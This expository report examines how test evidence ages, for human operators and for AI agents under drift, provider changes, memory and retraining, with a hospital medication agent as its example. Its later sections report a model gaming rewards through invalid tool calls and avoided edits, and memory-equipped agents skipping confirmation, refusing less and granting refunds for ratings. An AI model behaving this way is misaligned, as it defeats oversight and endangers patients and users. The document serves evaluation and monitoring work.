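Pilots have shorter deadlines for specific skills. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* covers airline pilots, and eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* covers pilots in command more generally. The main requirements in the summer 2026 texts were:

| Activity | Recent practice required | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Airline flying | Three takeoffs and landings in that aircraft type within 90 days | Three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure |
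| Carrying passengers at night | Three night takeoffs and landings within 90 days | Repeat the required practice |
| Flying by instruments | Six instrument approaches, plus holding and course-tracking tasks, within six months | A proficiency check if the lapse exceeds six months |

A pilot who flies every day, but only in daylight, can therefore lose the right to carry passengers at night. This is sensible, because daytime flying doesn't provide the same practice. The deadlines don't depend on how quickly a pilot forgets, but the check pilot who supervises an airline pilot's return can require extra manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

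The Delft participants had lost measurable skill after two months, less than the 90 days allowed for landings. But they were beginners with four days of practice, and their task was not landing an aircraft, so the result does not show that the 90-day limit is too long.

Practice on one version of an aircraft may also fail to prepare a pilot for a modified one, so airlines give differences training to crews who switch between versions. Under eCFR's *§ 121.418 Differences training and related aircraft differences training*, this training includes the relevant parts of initial ground and flight training, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive subjects and manoeuvres it finds unnecessary. A pilot whose new aircraft has a different autopilot might therefore study and practise with it without repeating the whole course.

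FAA specialist boards evaluate new and modified aircraft and determine how much differences training pilots need, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025). In doing so, they decide which of a pilot's existing skills still apply. If a board overlooks a difference, a pilot can complete all the required training and still be unprepared for it.

### How evidence about operators ages

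An operator's test result becomes less reliable with time and disuse, and this happens separately for each person and skill. Suppose two operators do equally well on the same loss-of-cooling drill in January, and both pass. By June, one has repeated it twice on the simulator, while the other has been on leave. The plant now has much better evidence about the first operator's current skill than about the second's.

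Operators can also learn bad habits through practice. Suppose operators must confirm each valve position with a second instrument, and this check reveals a fault once in 1,000 times. An operator who skips the check 500 times has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never missing a fault. Skipping it saves time, and the operator will probably conclude that the check is unnecessary. The habit grows stronger with experience. Supervisors are more likely to notice it by watching the operator at work than through a written examination, and the standard US requalification programme requires both.

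Long experience can mislead a whole team as well. Klostermann and colleagues describe a chemical plant where staff prepared for Hurricane Harvey but underestimated how dangerous the flooding could be. The site had flooded severely before, but none of the experienced operators remembered how bad it had been. The staff could not keep flammable material cool enough, and it decomposed and caught fire.

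Staff turnover changes a team gradually, whereas an update to a shared AI model can change every copy at once. Suppose a plant tests all ten of its operators and then replaces one a year. After three years, at least seven of the tested operators are still there, although their results are old. The plant can test each newcomer on arrival and keep its evidence about the other nine.

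## How evidence about an unchanged model version ages

Test results for a fixed model version become less accurate over time because the hospital's orders and the software around the weights change. The version itself does not change, so a test of it could in principle stay accurate for years if the orders and software stayed the same. A human operator's test results, by contrast, lose value because the operator changes.

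### What fixed weights preserve

Unless somebody adds memory or continued training, the medication-order agent has the same weights in December as when it passed its test in January. It does not get tired at the end of a shift or forget a rare drug interaction it has not seen for months. Weights don't decay as an operator's skill does, so they alone give no reason to retest the agent on a fixed schedule, the way plants must retest reactor operators.

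Old results also still count in full when new ones arrive. Suppose pharmacists closely review another 4,600 orders from the same mix and again find no critical error. The hospital can combine the two tests, and 9,200 orders without a critical error support a limit of 1 in 2,000 on the critical-error rate at 99% confidence, half the earlier limit. If the operator were human, an assessor would have to give the older test less weight.

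Some measurements support this picture. Deployers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests from their software to the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports sending hourly test requests to 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) and detecting no change in a combined 6.9 years of observation.

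### A change in the mix of orders

The agent's error rate of 2% is an average over different kinds of order. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 test orders were routine and the agent got 90 of them wrong, a rate of 1%. The other 1,000 were unusual, for example because the patient had kidney failure, and the agent got 110 of them wrong, a rate of 11%. Multiplying each rate by its share of the orders and adding the results gives the overall rate:

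0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2.0%

The hospital then expands its specialist wards, and unusual orders rise to 30% of the total:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4.0%

The error rate has doubled, although the weights are the same and the agent is as good at each type of order as before.

The same calculation, called reweighting, corrects the estimate. The hospital sorts its old test results by order type, counts how often each type occurs now, and recalculates the average, without pharmacists having to check any new answers. The new estimate is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 4.6%, because it depends more on the 1,000 unusual orders. If pharmacists checked another 3,000 unusual orders and the error rate on these orders stayed at 11%, the interval would narrow to about 3.7% to 4.3%.

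The critical-error test found no errors, so it provides no separate rates to reweight. The hospital has to assume the worst case, as in the earlier children's ward example. If unusual orders made up 10% of that test too, their share has tripled, so the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000.

Reweighting also assumes that the mix of orders within each type stays the same. Suppose that among the unusual orders in the test, the agent got 50 of the 200 for newborns wrong (25%) and 60 of the 800 others (7.5%). If orders for newborns later make up half of the unusual orders, the error rate for unusual orders rises to about 16% and the overall rate to 5.6%. A hospital that counted only "routine" and "unusual" orders would still calculate 4.0%. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer test cases in each. With 50 errors in 200 orders, the true rate for newborns could easily be from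 19% to 31%.

Difficult orders may also arrive in runs. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that the inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, and that the program's environment can shift so that it keeps supplying inputs from one such cluster. During an outbreak, for example, the hospital might receive the same unusual order all week. The error rate that week could then be much higher than the monthly average of 4%.

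### New drugs and changed facts

Reweighting needs an error rate for every type of order, and the test provides none for a drug that did not exist when the test was run. Suppose a new drug comes to account for 2% of orders, and the agent's error rate on the other 98% is 4.0%. The overall rate is then between 3.9%, if the agent makes no errors with the new drug, and 5.9%, if it gets every order for it wrong. The hospital might tolerate that range for nuisance errors, but the agent could make a critical error on every order for the new drug, which would be 20 times the original limit of 1 in 1,000. The hospital therefore has to test the agent on the new drug or send those orders to a pharmacist.

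A drug newer than the training data is especially risky because the model's weights contain no information about it, so the agent depends entirely on the drug database it consults.

The right answer can also change while the orders stay the same. Suppose a regulator halves the maximum dose of an old drug. If the agent keeps approving the old dose, an answer that was correct during the test is now an error, perhaps a critical one. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, and they call a change in the inputs data drift. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that both kinds of drift have significantly degraded clinical prediction models.

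If the hospital saved the agent's test answers, pharmacists can regrade the affected ones under the new rule to find out how many old approvals are now wrong. The hospital must run the agent again to see whether an updated database corrects them.

### Changes in the surrounding software

Updating the database changes the tested system, even though the weights stay the same. Many other parts can change too, as in these invented examples:

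| Part | Example of a change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The hospital asks for shorter explanations | The agent leaves out a warning |
| Tools | The database switches from milligrams to micrograms | The agent misreads a dose by a factor of 1,000 |
| Retrieval | A search returns five patient notes instead of ten | The agent misses an allergy |
| Sampling | The provider changes the default setting for randomness | Unlikely answers become more common |
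| Numerical precision | The provider rounds the weights to save memory | Some close decisions change |
| Serving code | The provider sends requests to different servers | A fault affects only some orders |

Zhou points out that new instructions, document searches or reference documents can change a product's behaviour without a visible change to the application code around the model. The hospital's software team could therefore truthfully report that it had changed no code.

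Quantization, which means rounding a model's weights, changes those weights, but the model often keeps its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined seven companies that host other developers' models and found that only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model. For example, Together AI disclosed that it served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq did not disclose the precision it used for the same model.

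Answers can also vary when nobody has changed anything. Some randomness in choosing words is deliberate. Servers also process many requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the rounding in the calculation. A different answer to a repeated question is therefore weak evidence of a change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same model version gave a different answer when asked again at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

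### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its infrastructure, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports.

The first was a routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

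The second fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, caused errors as the models generated text. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that picks the most likely next pieces of text, so the system chose poorer ones too often. InfoQ reports that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident record also lists some Sonnet 4 requests and Opus 3 as affected by what seems to be the same fault.

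Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults at first, and the company credited users' detailed reports with helping to find them. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of hardware, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. By 12 September it had identified the causes and fixed or worked around them. It denied ever lowering quality because of demand, and promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring.

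A deployer could also easily have missed such a fault. Suppose the hospital's agent had used Sonnet 4, and that its error rate rose from 2% to 10% on requests sent to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, its overall error rate would have been 3.3%. If the hospital had rerun 200 test orders during that hour, it would have expected six or seven errors instead of four. An agent with the usual 2% error rate makes seven or more errors in 200 orders about one time in nine, so seven errors would not have been strong evidence of a fault.

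### Changes behind fixed names in 2026

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes, all in the software around the models:

| Dates | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent |
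| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | Anthropic added an instruction to write less | One evaluation later showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. It found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff had also been using different builds of the product than the public had. An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first towards editing code immediately, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims.

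None of the three problems affected the API, so a deployer that used the same models through it would have avoided them. A test of a model therefore does not cover a product that contains it, even when both come from the same provider.

The behaviour of a fixed version accessed through an API may also change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. He made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts a year later. The extra investment for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. The nine effects he measured differed significantly between the two runs when tested together (p = 0.005), but no single effect did after the strictest correction for multiple tests. A further run five weeks later showed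 no detectable change.

This is moderate evidence that something changed during the year. Facchini did not record the model name that OpenAI's system returned in 2025, and he can't tell whether the weights or the serving software changed. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect output.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a larger change under one fixed Claude name. At the same low effort setting, the model used its extra reasoning step on 59% of repeated questions in June and on none of them later. Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But if a hospital's agent relied on that step to check doses, its error rate could change even with the same weights.

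### Detecting a silent change from outside

The most direct check is to send the same questions regularly and mark the answers. This measures what the deployer cares about, but detecting a small change takes many questions, so researchers have looked for signals that need fewer.

One approach, used in model equality testing, is to collect many responses to the same prompts at two times and test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test requires a lot of text but no answer key.

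Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Their program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages these values over several requests, then compares the averages from two periods. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the requests between the periods and counts how often the difference is at least as large. The method works because most changes to a model shift nearly all of its probabilities slightly. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities.

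*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the text a model returns. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost tied when the randomness setting is at its minimum, because a tiny change in the model can break the tie. If an unchanged model gives each word half the time, three requests with the same prompt all produce the same word with probability 2 × (1/2)^3 = 1/4. With five such prompts, all five give matching results by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. If a change has broken every tie, all five match every time. The actual test is less all-or-nothing than this example, and compares how often each word appears now with how often it appeared in 50 earlier samples.

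Both teams tested their methods on models that they had deliberately altered, for example with a little extra training. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher alarm score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices:

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
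| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied words | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a larger set of models and changes, so its AUC isn't exactly comparable with the others, but the difference in cost is still large enough to matter.

The token-probability method flagged 37 suspected changes at 189 commercial endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with openly published weights, which many companies can host. The nearly-tied-word method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of those 8, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Most of the other detections remain unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two did not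 reply and two declined to give details.

A provider might also replace the model for only some requests. If the weights are public, an auditor can run a reference copy and compare its responses with the API's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each API response among many responses from the reference copy. If the two models match, the ranks should spread evenly from low to high.

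But honest providers also use different settings, and a test has to allow for this. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that, with this allowance, the ranking test and model equality testing never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Its own method measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce each response, adjusts for differences that affect all the responses, and counts those that are still very unlikely. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of checks on honest endpoints. Each check cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. But in one setting the method never detected an older release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

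The hospital can't use a reference copy if its provider keeps the weights private. The cheaper checks would still be worthwhile, but they can miss faults that affect few requests. If 16% of requests go to faulty servers, 15 test requests will all miss those servers about 7% of the time; if only 1% do, that rises to 86%. The checks also cover only the start of an answer, and an alarm does not show whether medication errors have become more common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend using their method to trigger more thorough tests, which seems the right use for it.

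Contracts can also hinder outside checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

### Fixed versions and retirement

Choosing a fixed version protects a deployer from planned replacements, but not from changes in how the provider runs the model. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied offered versioned names, such as dated ones, but only five documented names that let a customer stay on one version. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they received was the one in the published safety tests. Such verification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents.

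Even a numbered version name can lead to a new model. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini reports that Google announced the change in its changelog, but the model's responses did not reveal it. A hospital still using the old name would have had to read the changelog to learn that its test results no longer applied.

Providers also retire versions, usually with some notice. Facchini compared the notice periods in providers' documentation with what they did:

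| Provider or host | Stated notice for standard models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Google | None stated for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 removed from shared servers in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 to stay until at least September 2027 |

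OpenAI and Mistral both gave half their stated notice. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not say whether either applied. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, and providers can edit the documentation that contains the notice periods.

The same model can also stay available longer at one company than at another. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. The hospital could use its evidence for longer by moving to another host, but it would first have to check the new host's filters, numerical precision and serving software. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely, but has to control all three itself.

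GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and is due to shut down in January 2027, so even a test run on its release day would have been useful for only 21 months. The notice period also limits how much testing a deployer can do before it has to switch models. If a close review takes five minutes per order, one pharmacist working full time needs almost ten weeks to review 4,600 orders, which is longer than the 60-day notice period.

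## Models that keep learning after deployment

Even if the hospital keeps its medication-order agent on one model version for a year, the agent can change, because the software around the model's weights can save lessons from the agent's work. At least one company also retrains a model's weights on data from live use. A deployed model can learn from the text of the current session, from written notes that it consults later, and from frequent retraining.

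### Learning within a session

In-context learning means that a model does a task better because its input contains examples or corrections. For example, a pharmacist might start a session by pasting in five orders from a new ward, with the right decision for each. These examples can improve the model's answers for the rest of that session, but the next session starts without them.

Adding worked examples to a model's input can improve its scores only slightly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. The agent averaged 42.4% without examples and 46.0% with as many as would fit in its input. On two tests of financial analysis, examples raised the average score from 69.1% to 69.6%, and the score on one test fell slightly.

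Most of the hospital's evidence still applies with this kind of learning, because every session starts from the same point. But the test sessions have to be as long as the real ones. If the hospital tested each order in a fresh session and then lets the agent work through a ward's whole list in one session, the agent will process the fortieth order with 39 earlier answers in its context, some of which may be wrong.

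### Written memory

The software can make a lesson last longer by saving it outside the model and adding it to the input of later sessions. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a task arrives, the software searches the saved lessons for ones from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. The agent then writes new lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself, and the software saves them for later tasks.

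Ouyang and colleagues compared agents with and without this memory on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, and on SWE-Bench-Verified, where it repairs faults in software:

| Model | Task | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Websites | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Websites | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Websites | 41.7% | 46.3% |
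| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Software repair | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software repair | 54.0% | 57.4% |

On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to lessons from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%.

Zhang and colleagues' own method produced a larger gain. Their agent keeps a long "playbook" of separate entries and counts how often each has helped or misled it. One component attempts the task, a second works out what went right or wrong, and a third adds or edits entries. The agent's average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4% to 59.5% after a warm-up on training tasks, without an answer key. A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), has the agent improve both such material and its procedure for writing it, and reports training 13.6 times as fast.

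In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested the kind of feedback that a working organisation already has. Their agents served simulated bank customers and had to find the rules in about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times. Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after each failure. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

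These figures probably overstate what the hospital could expect. The tasks repeated, so later attempts partly measured whether the agent could look up an answer it had already received. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. With success-or-failure feedback alone, an agent that solved a task on one attempt solved it again on the next only 88% of the time.

### How stored lessons spread errors

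The usefulness of a memory depends on the feedback behind it. The judge in ReasoningBank was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% led to similar success rates, which suggests that the method tolerates some wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues found less tolerance in finance, where their agent's score on labelling documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3% without correct answers to learn from.

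Average scores can also hide new errors. If memory lets an agent solve ten new tasks but makes it fail five it used to solve, the average shows only a net gain of five. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) therefore counts gains and regressions separately, which is the right approach for a hospital that cares more about some errors than others.

An agent can relearn a wrong rule after someone deletes it. Suppose the medication-order agent misreads one record and saves the rule that a drug's dose limit applies to each dose, when it applies to each day. It approves several orders under that rule. An engineer deletes the rule, but the records of those approvals remain, and the agent derives the same rule from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this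 explanation but do not prove it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simpler path, in which a driving agent retrieves a faulty record, copies the mistake, and stores the result as a new record.

Wang and colleagues also found that a memory system's effect depends on the model. One design, ExpeL, cut Llama 4 Scout's success rate on simulated household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2% but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%. A deployer therefore can't assume that a memory system that worked with one model will work with another. Wang and colleagues propose that the agent keep only records of what happened, write new advice for each task, and then discard the advice. With this method, Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 54.7% of the same tasks, though a faulty record can still mislead the agent.

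Updating an agent's memory can make the agent less accurate. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model had to rewrite its entire memory at every step. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no memory.

### Safety behaviour as experience builds up

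Harmless experience can also make an agent less careful. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose users had told them to stop asking for confirmation during minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents saved notes about this, and in later sessions they faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where they should have checked with the user or run a test before acting. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks.

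The cause was partly how the notes were written. Raters judged 93% of them to be broader than the user's instruction. But when Liang and colleagues gave the agents the original conversation instead of a note, the unsafe rate was still 10% to 60%, so accurate records do not remove the problem. How broad a note looked also did not reliably predict how much harm it caused, so a supervisor can't make a memory safe just by reading it.

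Other notes affected judgment. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, the agents' notes led Opus 4.7 to report flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% before. The newer Claude Fable 5 did so in 54%. A medication checker with such a note might flag far more harmless orders. The experiments deliberately used tasks that the notes did not fit, so they show that this error can happen but don't measure how often it would happen in a hospital.

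*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how memory affects refusals. A programming agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds of saving strategies from ordinary software repairs. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. In a medical test where the user had been shot, an agent with a stored record of past cases offered only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply.

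The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It stayed safe until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The test was small, with ten requests at each check, but a hospital that tested such an agent at round 50 would have had no warning.

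*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests that ordinary experience has this effect because the stored lessons mostly describe how to get things done. For example, a note on how to light a stove is harmless until the agent gets a task in which it should not light anything.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, designed a test to separate the effect of memory from changes in the incoming work. They saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests with each copy. They also ran each request without memory, and counted a violation only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer, the agent without memory gave a safe one, and the unsafe content could have come from the memory. One simulated agent was an office assistant at a medical practice, where a typical failure would be using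 one diabetic patient's records in a reply to another.

Violations generally rose as the memory grew. On simulated work for the medical practice and a university registrar, they reached 30% to 50% with designs that search widely through old material, but stayed at about 10% to 20% with a design that keeps only recent material. These are not everyday error rates, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that were likely to cause trouble. Violations also rose with randomly chosen requests, though at a lower rate overall. The increase mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the earlier interactions, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

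### Retraining on live use

The most direct way to make a model learn from its work is to keep training it. Cursor does this with Composer, the model in its programming assistant. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards, which depend partly on the edits the model makes. It then adjusts all the weights, tests for serious regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day. Cursor first used the technique on Tab, another of its models.

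In a comparison between groups of users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so the model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor corrected both problems and found the second by monitoring how often the model edited code. A medication agent rewarded in a similar way might learn to send every hard order to a pharmacist.

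Further training can also erase earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common measure is backward transfer:

backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (final accuracy − accuracy just after training on that task)

If a model scores 80% on a task just after training on it and 60% after training on two others, that task contributes −20 percentage points.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the model on the new task while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version. But methods of this type were slow to replace outdated facts. Online reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers as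 the model produces them, was better at updating facts but sensitive to errors in the rewards. Forgetting also occurred without any change to the weights. A method that rewrote only the model's instructions gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that after the biology stage.

This trade-off is difficult for the hospital because an agent has to learn a new dose limit without losing the thousands of old ones that still apply. No method in the comparison did both well.

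Training can weaken safety behaviour too. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks, and all became less safe, even where the training data contained nothing openly harmful. One agent that had avoided phishing websites began to click on them. Extra safety training raised another model's safety score from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

### Comparison with an operator's experience

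| | Speed | Retention | Inspecting and erasing a lesson | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator experience | Days to years | Fades without use | Supervisors must infer it from tests and observation | One person, who may teach others |
| Session text | Immediate | Ends with the session | Easy to read and remove | One session |
| Written memory | After one task | Lasts until software edits or deletes it | Easy to read, but its effects can survive deletion | Every agent that shares the store |
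| Frequent retraining | Hours or days | Lasts until later training overwrites it | Hard to find in the weights; the maker can retrain or restore an old version | Every user of the new version |

An AI agent's written memory is the closest counterpart to an operator's experience. An operator's rarely used skills fade gradually, but a saved note stays as the agent wrote it until a program condenses the agent's notes, which can erase it at once. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) cites a working agent that was reliable for weeks and then got worse without warning after a program condensed its notes.

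Agents can also share lessons more widely than people can. In Tablan and colleagues' system, a lesson from one agent is available to every agent connected to the same store, even if they use different models. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it read the memory that Sonnet 5 had built, and Sonnet 5's rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral Large's. Wrong lessons can spread the same way. If one experienced pharmacist develops a bad habit, colleagues may still catch the resulting errors, but ten agents with a shared memory could all pick up the same bad habit within hours.

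### What happens to the evidence

When agents build separate memories, each installation becomes a different system. Suppose ten hospitals use the same model version and software on the same mix of orders, and the agent at each hospital reviews 460 orders without a critical error. If the agents have no memory, the hospitals can pool their results, and 4,600 orders without a critical error support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the critical error rate, at 99% confidence. If each agent has built its own memory, a hospital can rely only on its own 460 orders, which support a limit of about 1 in 100.

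Even within one hospital, a memory that grows during the test weakens the result. The earlier formula, (1 − p)^n, assumes that the critical-error rate p is the same for every order. If it changes, the chance of a clean test is the product of the separate chances:

P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This product is never greater than the original formula's value for the average rate, so a clean test still limits the average rate over the test, but not the rate at the end. Suppose the agent makes no critical errors in the first 4,500 orders, then saves a bad rule and has a 1% critical error rate for the last 100. The chance of a clean test is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The hospital could then conclude that the rate was at most 1 in 1,000 when it had become 1 in 100.

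The hospital can avoid this by freezing the memory before the test and keeping it read-only afterwards. The weights and the frozen memory then form one fixed system until the hospital approves a new copy of the memory. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend putting new facts in a memory that people can correct, and changing weights less often and only with regression tests. They also propose measuring drift as the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the case to a person. The hospital could run 1,000 saved orders with the old and new memories and have pharmacists first review the orders where the decision changed. Some of those changes would be random variation, and the measure would miss a wrong explanation given for an unchanged decision.

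Frequent retraining leaves much less time to test each version. If the hospital handles 4,600 orders a fortnight, an agent updated every five hours processes about 68 orders per version. Even if all 68 are free of critical errors, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence only that the critical error rate is below about 1 in 23. At five minutes an order, one pharmacist would need almost six hours to review them, and by then the hospital would already be using the next version.

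## What a version update does to individual errors

Suppose the hospital moves its medication-order agent to the provider's next model version. Pharmacists run the new version on the same 10,000 test orders, and it makes 150 errors where the old version made 200, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The new version corrects more than 50 of the old errors, but it also gets some orders wrong that the old version got right.

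### Fixed errors and new errors

The pharmacists can find these orders only by comparing the two versions order by order:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,720 | 80 | 9,800 |
| Old version wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 9,850 | 150 | 10,000 |

The new version fixed 130 errors and introduced 80, so the total fell by 50. The average would be the same if the version had fixed 50 errors and introduced none, or fixed 180 and introduced 130.

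A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) formalised the idea for image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training*, and Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied it to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* Both teams divide the number of negative flips by the total number of cases to get the negative flip rate, which is 80/10,000, or 0.8%, for the hospital.

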